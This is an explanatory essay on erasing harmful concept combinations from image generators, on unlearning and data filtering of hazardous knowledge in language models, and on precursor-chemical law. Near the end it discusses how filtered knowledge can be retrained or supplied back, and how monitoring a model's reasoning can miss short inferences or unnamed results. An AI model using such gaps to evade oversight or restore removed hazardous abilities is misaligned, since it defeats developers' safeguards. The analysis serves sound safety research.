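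*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the set to erase as a concept together with all its compositions, so a model with "car" erased should also stop generating small cars and red cars. Combination erasing differs from this ordinary concept erasure because it must remove a composition while keeping the concepts inside it.

For the invented family, a list of rules settled when some facts implied another. Images have no such list. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, write the condition for a harmful combination as

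$$(\forall v_i \in V,\; F(v_i) = 1) \;\wedge\; F(G(V)) = 0$$

Here *V* is a set of concepts, *G*(*V*) is the image the generator makes from them, and *F* is 1 for anything safe and 0 for anything unsafe. The formula is exact except for *F*, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an ideal judgement that agrees with platform policies and with people. Nobody has such a function, and people often disagree with platforms and with each other.

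Joining concepts with "and" also loses the relations between them. A harmless picture of a family dinner can contain a child, a bottle of wine and somebody drinking. A list of those concepts doesn't specify who is drinking what, as a sentence could.

Nie and colleagues see two main difficulties. First, many combinations of concepts express the same theme, and there is no established list of them, so erasing one leaves the others available. Second, a combination is closely entangled with its parts, so training the model not to draw kids drinking wine may make it worse at drawing kids.

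### Listing the combinations that share a theme

Their method, COGFD, has a step for each difficulty. It starts with one combination of concepts and has a language model, GPT-4, build a graph of related combinations. The graph contains three kinds of relation. For example, "kids drink wine" breaks down into kid, drink and wine, is equivalent to "children consume wine", and has "minor imbibes wine" as a special case. COGFD then picks one of the new combinations at random and repeats the procedure, for two rounds when the theme is harmful.

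GPT-4 makes mistakes at this, so a second GPT-4 agent reviews the first one's work. In one published example, the first agent had placed "youth drinks beverage" under "kids drink wine", and the reviewer narrowed it to alcoholic beverages. Without that correction, COGFD could have trained the image generator not to draw a teenager with a lemonade. The reviewer doesn't catch every mistake. In the graph for underage labour, it left "youth employee" as a case of children working in a factory, although the term also covers a sixteen-year-old with a summer job in a bookshop.

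### Separating the concepts

A diffusion model, the kind of image generator used here, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The early steps determine the main structure of the image and the late ones fill in detail. Nie and colleagues reason that a combination appears when the main features of several concepts occur in the same image, so COGFD concentrates on the early steps.

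Let *D*(*p*) be the distance, added up over the early steps, between the noise that the edited model predicts for a prompt *p* and the noise that a frozen copy of the original predicts. It is zero if the edit has changed nothing. For a combination *m* with parts *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

The model is trained to minimize this number. The first term shrinks as the edited model differs more from the original on the combination, and the second grows as it differs more from the original on the single concepts. Training therefore pushes the model to change what it draws for "kids drink wine" while leaving "kid" and "wine" alone.

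Nie and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, which strongly favours preservation. Before any editing, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Suppose training moves the combination by 3 and the parts by 0.05 in total. The loss falls to about 0.95. If the parts moved by 0.2 instead, the loss would rise to about 1.10. No edit can bring the loss below 1 if the parts move by more than ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, because the first term can fall by at most 0.1.

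The loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. A child with a glass of juice would satisfy the first term, and so would a grey blur. Because the model has to keep every component, the method suppresses only their appearance together, and the model retains everything it needs to draw the combination.

### What COGFD achieved

Nie and colleagues took most of their measurements on UnlearnCanvas, a harmless collection that pairs 20 objects with 50 painting styles. A typical target is a cat in sketch style. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the text-match score, a separate model's estimate of how well an image fits its caption. The table also includes versions of COGFD with one part changed.

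| Version | Erased combinations (lower is better) | Single concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| COGFD | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| Without breaking combinations into parts | 20.77 | 25.02 |
| Without equivalent combinations | 27.72 | 28.10 |
| Without special cases | 24.61 | 27.91 |
| Editing the last quarter of the steps instead of the first | 30.97 | 30.24 |

The full COGFD method reduced the score for combinations by 10.75 points and the score for single concepts by 1.65. Both components of the method seem to matter. When COGFD could not break a combination into single concepts, it could not protect those concepts and damaged them. It erased almost nothing when it edited the late steps.

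A second test on the same collection checked whether the model could still draw pictures that share an object or a style with the erased pair. If the erased pair is cats in sketch style, for example, these include a cat in another style and a horse in sketch style. Nie and colleagues erased 100 pairs with COGFD and with five older methods. Three of these, ESD, UCE and SalUn, also appeared in the resurgence experiments. Of the other two, FMN weakens the model's attention to a concept, and CA steers the concept towards a related one. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the right object or style.

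| What the classifier looked for | Original | COGFD | FMN | CA | ESD | UCE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, in images that share the erased object | 98.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 80.9 | 47.5 | 87.3 | 91.6 |
| Object, in images that share neither part | 98.8 | 94.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Style, in images that share the erased style | 98.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 41.1 | 73.1 | 42.8 |
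| Style, in images that share neither part | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.1 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 89.1 |

A method can remove a combination by erasing one of the permitted concepts in it, as SalUn did. It kept the objects nearly as well as COGFD but lost more than half of the style accuracy, so it removed "cat in sketch style" mostly by erasing sketches. ESD badly damaged both objects and styles. COGFD is the only one of the six methods that stayed above 90 per cent in every row.

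For harmful themes, Nie and colleagues built a test set called HarmfulCmb, with ten themes and 100 concept combinations for each. ChatGPT wrote the combinations, and the researchers kept those for which Stable Diffusion generated an image that fit the theme. For each method, they edited the model using one combination per theme, then generated five images for each of the other 99, giving 495 images per theme. People then judged whether the images were inappropriate. The model edited with COGFD produced fewer inappropriate images than those edited with older methods in all ten themes.

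This result is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the older methods worked from the single combination, while COGFD first expanded it into a list. Much of COGFD's advantage may come from the list, which might have helped an older method too. (The family experiment had a similar weakness, since the methods there never received the premises.) Second, GPT-4 wrote the list and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the test, so the two probably overlap more with each other than either would with real users' requests.

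There is some evidence that unfamiliar combinations are much harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained two image filters to recognise harmful combinations. One caught 90.6 per cent of new images when the pair was in its training data, but only 68.3 per cent when it was not. The other filter's rate fell from 84.9 to 69.9 per cent.

### An independent retest

Zhang and colleagues also tested COGFD on SDXL, a larger model, using ten concept pairs of their own. COGFD raised the defence rate, the share of prompts that did not produce an unsafe image containing both concepts, from 22.75 to 37.57 per cent. The model still drew both concepts together for 69.6 per cent of prompts, down from 81.3 per cent, so COGFD mostly failed to separate them. The best of the other eight defences they tested had a defence rate of only 44.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge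 that most of these methods had been tuned for an older model, so some of the failure may be due to poor tuning.

The preservation half of COGFD worked better. The model drew a single requested concept correctly in 95.4 per cent of images, down from 95.9, and on safe prompts with several concepts the share fell from 89.8 to 89.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also report a drop from 88.5 to 74.5 per cent on unrelated concepts and count it as damage. But they measured this on prompts for other harmful pairs, and a model that completes those pairs less often is arguably a little safer, so the drop is hard to interpret.

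Their survey of unedited models is more worrying. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a defence rate of 58.5 per cent, while the newer FLUX.1 had 1.6 per cent. The older model's rate was higher because it often failed to draw both requested concepts. It drew both only 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for FLUX.1. Generators get better at recombination as they get better at following instructions, so results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably make the problem look easier than it now is.

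### Damage to neighbouring concepts and to combining itself

COGFD's second term tries to protect concepts that are very close to the target, and erasure methods have a poor record there. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a test called EraseBench to measure this. It has over 100 concepts and covers four kinds of relationship:

- objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
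- artists with similar styles
- members of a broader group, such as goldfish and guppies
- things that people usually name together, such as the sun and the moon

They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion, erasing one concept from each group and then prompting for its neighbours. A classifier recognised 85.0 per cent of the lookalike objects from the original model and 65.4 per cent after erasure with Receler. For artists, recognition fell further, from 69.0 to 22.8 per cent. After erasure with UCE, the classifier still recognised 82.7 per cent of the lookalikes, but it also recognised the supposedly erased object in 41.8 per cent of images, against 8.1 per cent for Receler. Even when the right animal appeared, it often had misplaced body parts or other distortions. Eleven people compared pairs of images without knowing which model had made them, and mostly preferred those from the original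 model.

Amara and colleagues tried to protect neighbouring concepts while erasing cats by adding tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain set. The neighbours recovered only partly, and the model started generating cats again. The more neighbours they protected, the more the cats returned. This is a problem for erasing combinations, because a combination's closest neighbours are its own parts, which the developer always has to protect.

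A removal method can also damage the model's general ability to combine concepts. This damage can look like success, because a model that cannot put two objects in one picture will never draw a child with a glass of wine. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested for it by removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods and then asking for harmless scenes such as a green banana and a brown dog. ESD, one of those methods, reduced the model's accuracy from 35.1 to 24.0 per cent on two objects but only from 92.5 to 90.3 per cent on single objects, so a test of single objects alone would have shown little damage.

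EraseDiff removed nudity completely, but the model's average score for combining colours, shapes, positions and numbers fell from 0.321 to 0.052. SPM kept that score at 0.322 but removed nudity in only 59 per cent of cases. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe this trade-off as consistent, but their own table shows that ACE removed nudity in 99.5 per cent of cases without changing the average score, although the model got worse at placing objects to the left or right of each other.

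Newer work also suggests that particular methods cause much of the damage. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) erased ten everyday concepts together from a newer model, Z-Image, and reports that the edited model performed close to the original on harmless prompts. It gave the model a substitute for each erased concept, such as a dog for a cat, whereas COGFD's loss specifies no substitute. But these were single concepts, and the model did not have to keep any of them.

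### Separating an object from a style

The best results so far on removing combinations are for objects in particular styles. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that allows pictures of a public figure, but not in the distinctive style of a living artist. The platform needs to remove only the pairing and keep the person, and perhaps the style.

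Their method, DMU, uses example images in three groups: the target object in styles that should stay, the same object in styles that should go, and other objects in all styles. It averages the model's internal representation of the object over the first group. Training then moves the representation towards this average for images in the first group and away from it for images in the second. Ordinary training on the first and third groups preserves the model's other abilities.

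The table shows results, in per cent, for removing six styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some methods handled all six at once and others one after another.

| Method | Object missing in unwanted styles | Object kept in other styles | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMU, all at once | 87.1 | 89.4 | 85.6 |
| SSDA, all at once | 41.5 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| DMU, one by one | 91.1 | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| CUIG, one by one | 56.3 | 72.1 | 91.6 |
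| ESD, one by one | 100.0 | 11.9 | 24.0 |

DMU did even better on SDXL, with 100, 98.1 and 89.8 per cent. COGFD struggled on the same model, so SDXL can't be inherently resistant to separation. But DMU's task was quite different, because Xiao and colleagues had example images already sorted into wanted and unwanted, and a complete list of the styles to remove. They never had to work out what else might count as a cat in the style of Van Gogh. No such list exists for a theme such as underage drinking. Even with a list, erasure weakened at 25 or 30 styles, then recovered to about 85 per cent when they doubled the training.

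Xiao and colleagues did not test whether someone could recover the erased pairs. That test matters because harmless fine-tuning readily brought back cars and celebrities. A pair may be even easier to restore, since the model still has both concepts intact.

### Who decides that a combination is harmful

A developer can check fairly objectively whether a picture shows a cat in sketch style, but judging whether a picture is inappropriate is less objective, as the ten themes in HarmfulCmb illustrate. Five involve minors drinking, smoking, driving, using weapons or working. The other five are drunk driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, Muslims with pork, and Muslims drinking alcohol. Nie and colleagues write in their limitations that the set covers only content related to minors, but half of the themes don't fit that description.

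Those last three themes involve adults doing things that are legal in most countries. A picture of a Muslim with a pork dish can be an insult, but it can also show somebody's life accurately, since some Muslims eat pork and many more cook it for other people or work in kitchens that serve it. Some of the test combinations for this theme describe people who are only discussing such a meal. If a developer erases the theme, the model applies a religious rule to everyone it draws as Muslim, whether or not they accept the rule. It also has to identify who looks Muslim, probably by their clothing. The edit may therefore keep women in headscarves out of pictures of bars, which is itself a stereotype.

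Even the clearer themes cover legitimate pictures. A health service might want a poster about teenage drinking or smoking in pregnancy, and a publisher might need a picture of children working in a Victorian mill for a history textbook. A theme describes what a picture contains, but people usually object to how the picture is used. One can argue that the loss is small for underage drinking and the developer should accept it, but I expect few people would say that about the history of child labour.

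Experts also disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that combinations involving religion caused severe disputes over whether to classify them as hate, harassment or humiliation, and they merged their ten original categories into six. Three annotators then labeled each image by majority vote, with an agreement score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues also trained an automatic judge on their own images. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on that material but only 0.49 on HarmfulCmb. Unfamiliar objects must explain part of the drop, but the two teams may also have understood harm somewhat differently.

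A majority vote among three experts can hide disagreement in the wider public. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings of generated images from people of different backgrounds and found that ratings differed between groups. When a combination of concepts offends one group but seems ordinary to another, an average rating doesn't represent either group's view.

AI models can get this decision wrong. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied sets of images that are harmless one by one but convey something harmful as a series. Three leading models of the time labelled the sets, but they disagreed on so many that the team brought in human annotators. In the final test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94.1 per cent of the harmful sets but also flagged about a third of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 flagged only 6.3 per cent of the safe sets but missed about a quarter of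 the harmful ones. Combination erasing can't remove such series either, because no single image contains the combination.

Judgements about combinations also change over time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or political event can make a previously innocent pairing offensive, and presumably the offence can fade. A platform that filters its outputs can change a rule the same day, but a developer who has published an edited model can't undo the edit in copies people have already downloaded.

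## Whether removing dangerous knowledge can work when the general knowledge stays

Facts and image themes are at least identifiable targets for removal, but developers who worry about misuse usually want to remove an ability, such as being able to help someone break into computers. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically localized information such as a particular fact, from capability, which arises when many pieces of knowledge work together, often across subjects. For example, a model needs only knowledge to list the ingredients of a soufflé, but it needs a capability to work out why a particular soufflé collapsed.

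### The argument against removal

The case against unlearning as a safeguard has four steps:

- Dangerous abilities draw on general knowledge.
- A useful model has to keep that general knowledge.
- A capable model can combine what it keeps.
- Removal therefore either leaves the ability within reach or takes away too much.

Barez and colleagues accept this argument but are more hopeful about removing identifiable data, such as one person's records. They also think unlearning can still be one safeguard among several.

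In the best-known example, Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. To rule this out, a developer would have to remove high-school chemistry from the model, which would probably be far too broad. But they add in a footnote that a formula is not enough to produce a molecule, so the example shows that a school course can lead to dangerous information, but not that it can lead to a dangerous ability.

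They also warn policymakers against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten called the same hope about computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A single-purpose machine such as a toaster can't design a weapon, but it can't do much else either.

Another version of the argument starts from compositional generalisation, the ability to use familiar pieces in combinations that never appeared in training. When two facts imply a third, as in Camila's family, a developer who wants to remove the third and keep the other two has two options. One is to disable the model's ability to draw inferences, which would ruin the model. The other is to train it to reason normally about everything except those two facts together. But neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and an exception for one pair of facts is not simple. The exception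 is likely to be either so shallow that a little more training undoes it or so broad that it damages other reasoning.

That last step is plausible but not proven. Methods that erase a combination of image concepts try to make such an exception. COGFD mostly failed at this in the independent retest, while DMU did fairly well when it had a complete list of the pairings to remove. The argument is also much weaker for rare facts that have few connections to other knowledge.

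### Knowledge that textbooks do not imply

A developer may be able to remove the knowledge behind a dangerous ability and keep general knowledge if the ability depends on measured facts or practical knowledge. A physics textbook explains why metals expand when they get hot, but somebody had to measure how much brass expands. Practical knowledge includes a baker's sense of when dough is ready, which even the baker may struggle to put into words.

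The strongest evidence that removing dangerous knowledge can work when the general knowledge stays comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch and kept the unwanted material out of the training data, rather than making a trained model forget it. That material was biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

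A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strict filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the main training data and 9.4 per cent of the data for the final stage. A milder filter used a second AI model to re-examine the flagged documents in the final-stage data and restored those it judged harmless. Both filters were deliberately designed to remove too much rather than too little.

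To test the results, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted a public test because the existing ones were private and narrow, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). The questions cover knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge, so researchers can test a model without publishing anything dangerous.

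Each biology question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions that shows the model one answer at a time and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

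On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on general tests, with no overall loss outside biology. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one but worse than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted material.

The filtered models were still trained on plenty of ordinary science, yet they did not fill in the missing answers from it. This is good evidence that the facts in the test don't follow easily from general knowledge. But the models were weak even for their size and had to answer immediately, so a stronger model with time to reason might have worked out more.

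### What a low WMDP score leaves open

Each WMDP question tests a single fact, so scores are weak evidence of whether a model can combine facts. A model that scores at chance might still work out hazardous information over a long conversation, and a model that scores well might be unable to carry out a project. Bogen and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions don't test open-ended reasoning with information that a user supplies.

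WMDP scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models on machine-written documents full of false biology, expecting this to suppress the real facts, but scores often went up. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the questions. Even when a lower score does reflect a loss of facts, that loss is only indirect evidence that the model has lost an ability.

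A study of protein models gives a better idea of how far general knowledge extends. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

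Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. On all other proteins, the two improved equally. Learning about proteins in general therefore gave the filtered model roughly 36 per cent of the unfiltered model's improvement on viral proteins, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 60 per cent. Most of the loss from filtering came from a single family of viruses, and for some families filtering made almost no difference.

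The gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models grew with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. These results are evidence against a simple version of the dual-use argument, in which scale alone makes up for missing data. They are weaker evidence against a version that relies on reasoning, because none of these models was built to reason at length.

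Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no such knowledge. If they are right, developers can judge whether filtering is likely to remove an ability by how much exact information it requires.

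### How much a useful model has to keep

The claim that useful models need general knowledge is hard to dispute for general-purpose models, but it applies less to specialised ones. An assistant that sells railway tickets can do without organic chemistry. In general-purpose models, the same knowledge often serves both attack and defence. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Removing that knowledge could therefore make the model's own work less safe.

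Still, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that developers can remove more than the argument implies. Filtering out nearly a tenth of the training documents did little harm to performance on standard tests. By contrast, unlearning after training badly damaged a model's answers to safe questions close to the hazardous topic in an experiment by Diamant and colleagues. But the two experiments used different questions, and *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that filtering may have effects that standard tests miss. Biologists who work near the filtered topic would probably be the first to notice them.

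A developer also doesn't have to give every user the same model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run a filtered model and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small group of parameters during training, so the developer can delete them from the public version and keep them in a restricted one. Both approaches reduce the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but the company must decide whom to trust and keep control of the restricted material.

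### Whether a model can combine what it keeps

A model may know the individual facts and still be unable to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compares models that have equally stable knowledge of facts about time but differ by as much as 47 percentage points in combining them. The better model learned through trial and error, with a check on its final answers, while the worse one learned to imitate the better one's written reasoning.

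Whether a model can recombine its knowledge also depends heavily on how its developer trained it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes an experiment that left out every training problem combining one particular operation with others. The model then did worse on new, longer problems that required that operation. Adding some shorter combined problems largely restored its performance. Developers have a strong reason to train models to recombine knowledge, since much of what customers pay for is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

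Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested the argument almost directly, with a harmless subject, in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They made three small language models unlearn classic computer science algorithms, one at a time, then gave them programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. The models kept their general programming knowledge, could run code, and received feedback when a solution failed. For each of the 20 algorithms, every model had 128 attempts at each of three levels of help. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

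| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms never came back in any model. The two models that reason before answering had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. Simple algorithms usually came back. Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, came back in 96 per cent of one model's attempts, although that model had shown no knowledge of it when questioned directly. Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices never came back in 384 attempts.

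A step-by-step hint explains the whole algorithm in ordinary language, so anyone who can write one already knows what the model is supposed to have lost. General hints would be more realistic for a user who knows only roughly what to look for, but they raised the averages by just 5 to 9 points.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate invention from memory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may have left some knowledge of the algorithms in place, so they treat the recovery rates as approximate upper bounds on what the models could reinvent. When they skipped unlearning and only prevented models from writing an algorithm's name, success fell by an average of 23 points. This suggests that models often solve such problems by recalling a named method, and have more trouble when they must reach it another way.

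These models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the best models of late 2026 can do much more. Some systems have already gone beyond reinvention. Zhao and colleagues point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which are built on language models and have discovered algorithms that outperform the best known human-designed ones on selected tasks. Nobody had written those algorithms down, so the systems had to build them from what was already known. That makes the third step of the argument hard to dispute for programming, although other fields may be harder.

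### Why checking matters

Programming is an especially favourable case because a computer can run each attempt and find many of the mistakes. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose the model can recognise a failed step and try it once more. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the chance of success becomes

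$$0.9975^{20} \approx 0.95$$

With a second attempt, the same model goes from failing most of the time to almost always succeeding, without knowing anything new. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real errors are seldom independent, and a model that misunderstands a step may repeat its mistake.

Zhao and colleagues measured something similar. One of their models succeeded in 20.5 per cent of attempts without written feedback, 30.1 per cent with its own feedback, and 36.6 per cent with feedback from a stronger model. But it recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in all three cases. Feedback made the model more reliable on algorithms it could already recover, but did not increase the number it could recover.

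Outside mathematics and programming, checking may take materials, equipment and weeks of work. Bogen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a model can suggest molecules, but only experiments and trials can show whether they are safe for people. A model that has lost practical knowledge would have to recover it through similar tests, or depend on a user who can run them. So the new algorithms strengthen the claim that models can combine knowledge, but they don't show that a model can replace knowledge people gained by experiment.

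### Removal as a way to raise the cost

Removal can be useful without making the output impossible if recombination takes skill, time and testing. Bogen and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks, under which a model is high-risk if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help towards a mass-casualty threat. By that standard, removal achieves a good deal if only experts can still produce the output.

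How well removal protects against misuse depends partly on how easily someone can train the knowledge back in. Further training usually undid earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed topic. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

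However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step training run would cost only about 50 dollars in computing, and restoring the largest of their own protein models cost at most about 80 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but expect good training material to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's developers reported spending over 200,000 dollars on its questions and datasets. That obstacle is smaller when the removed material is already public and well organised, as protein sequences are.

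Newer work makes retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts from the training data and repeatedly suppressed medical knowledge during the original training. Restoring the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model would then take more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. If that factor carried over to *Deep Ignorance*, the cost would rise from about 50 dollars to about 1,000, which might deter a casual user but would hardly deter an organised group. Finding enough text may be a bigger obstacle for such a group than the money.

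A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, which is called ununlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. However, no defence withstood further training combined with supplied summaries.

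O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply when one passage contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when the answer is scattered across fifty harmless passages, because the model would then be connecting them. Their test did not cover that case, since each summary contained the answer to its question.

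### Whether forced reasoning is easier to observe

Even when a model can reconstruct what was removed, removal may have the further benefit of making the attempt easier to detect. A model that has to derive an answer rather than recall it may need to write out many intermediate steps, which the company running it can monitor. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model arrived at something like Dijkstra's algorithm, a method for finding shortest routes, only in its eleventh round of attempts, so a monitor would have had ten earlier rounds in which to notice what the model was working toward.

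Monitoring a model's reasoning helps less when the inference is short. A model can conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia without writing anything down, and a more capable model can presumably make longer inferences this way. A monitor also has to recognise a result that nobody has named yet. When Zhao and colleagues prevented models from writing an algorithm's name, the models still solved at least one problem for 92.5 per cent of the algorithms on average, so a monitor that only searched for names would have missed those solutions. If a developer has published the model's parameters, whoever runs a copy decides whether anybody reads its reasoning.

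## How the law controls ingredients that also have lawful uses

Legislators had to deal with harmless parts that become dangerous together long before AI developers did. Fertilisers, solvents, cleaning products and cold medicines can contain substances that criminals also use to make drugs or explosives. Lawyers call these substances "precursors" and use the term "diversion" for their movement from lawful trade into illicit use. A total ban would disrupt a lot of farming and manufacturing to stop very few buyers, so governments usually let the trade continue and attach legal duties to it.

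### Danger and usefulness

Precursor laws sort substances into tiers by how dangerous they are and how many people need them for something lawful. Duties increase with the danger and decrease with the lawful need. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers explosives precursors, states its criteria: the level of threat, the volume of trade, and whether a weaker version of the substance would still do its lawful job while being much less useful for making explosives.

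A government can simply prohibit a dangerous substance that has almost no lawful use. When a dangerous substance is also common, the law can't rely mainly on which substance it is, and has to consider how much of it changes hands, how strong it is, and who wants it. Four sets of rules treat these factors quite differently, partly because they were written to stop different groups: drug traffickers, governments with secret weapons programmes, and people who build bombs at home.

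### The 1988 drug trafficking convention

The 1988 United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances lists precursors in Tables I and II. Table I generally contains the chemicals that are more critical to making drugs (Little Pro, 2016), and its rules are stricter.

The convention binds governments, which then write their own rules for companies. Article 12 obliges each country to take the measures it considers appropriate to prevent diversion. For substances in either table, governments must monitor international trade for suspicious orders and require proper labels and documents on shipments. Companies must keep the documents for at least two years. A government that suspects a shipment is going to an illegal laboratory must warn the other countries involved.

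Table I chemicals are also subject to pre-export notice. An importing country can ask for advance notice of every Table I shipment to its territory, and exporting countries must then supply the names of the exporter and importer, the substance, the quantity, the expected point of entry and the expected date of dispatch. Suppose a company in one country orders twenty tonnes of a Table I chemical from another. Before the goods leave, officials in the importing country can check whether the company exists, whether it placed the order, and whether a business of its size could use that much, and they can object if something is wrong.

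The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of independent experts that monitors the drug treaties, runs PEN Online, a system governments use to exchange these notices in real time. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, INCB opened a voluntary companion system in 2022 for chemicals outside the two tables.

Either a government or INCB can start the process of adding a substance to a table. INCB then assesses whether criminals use the substance frequently and whether the resulting drug production is serious enough to justify international action. It must consider how extensive and varied the lawful uses are, and how easily lawful users and criminals could each switch to a substitute. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, makes the decision, which requires a two-thirds majority.

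Customs officers also have to recognise the name on a drum before they can apply the rules for its contents. INCB (2026) publishes the tables with each substance's customs code and its name in English, French and Spanish, and refers governments to a separate dictionary for synonyms and trade names.

Article 13 of the United Nations text, which covers materials and equipment, is much looser. It calls for governments to take "such measures as they deem appropriate" to prevent trade in and diversion of equipment for illicit drug production, and it has no list and no notices. This is understandable because ordinary laboratory equipment has so many lawful uses, but it leaves a great deal for each country to decide.

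National rules under the convention can therefore differ, and they change more often than the treaty. The European Union has one regulation for trade in drug precursors within its borders and another for trade across them. A December 2025 proposal would merge the two and remove some paperwork for lawful trade, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*. Two parliamentary committees backed the draft by 85 votes to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported in November. Suppliers of some higher-risk chemicals would have to register if they sell more than certain quantities, and online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before publishing a listing.

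### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. The ban covers any toxic chemical or precursor that someone makes or keeps for use in a weapon, even if the convention doesn't list it. Inspectors can't visit every chemical plant in the world, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and where inspectors may go.

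Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that have been used as weapons or are very close to being weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. Countries may keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk and that industry does make in large quantities. It has 17 entries, according to the UK National Authority's guidance for British companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

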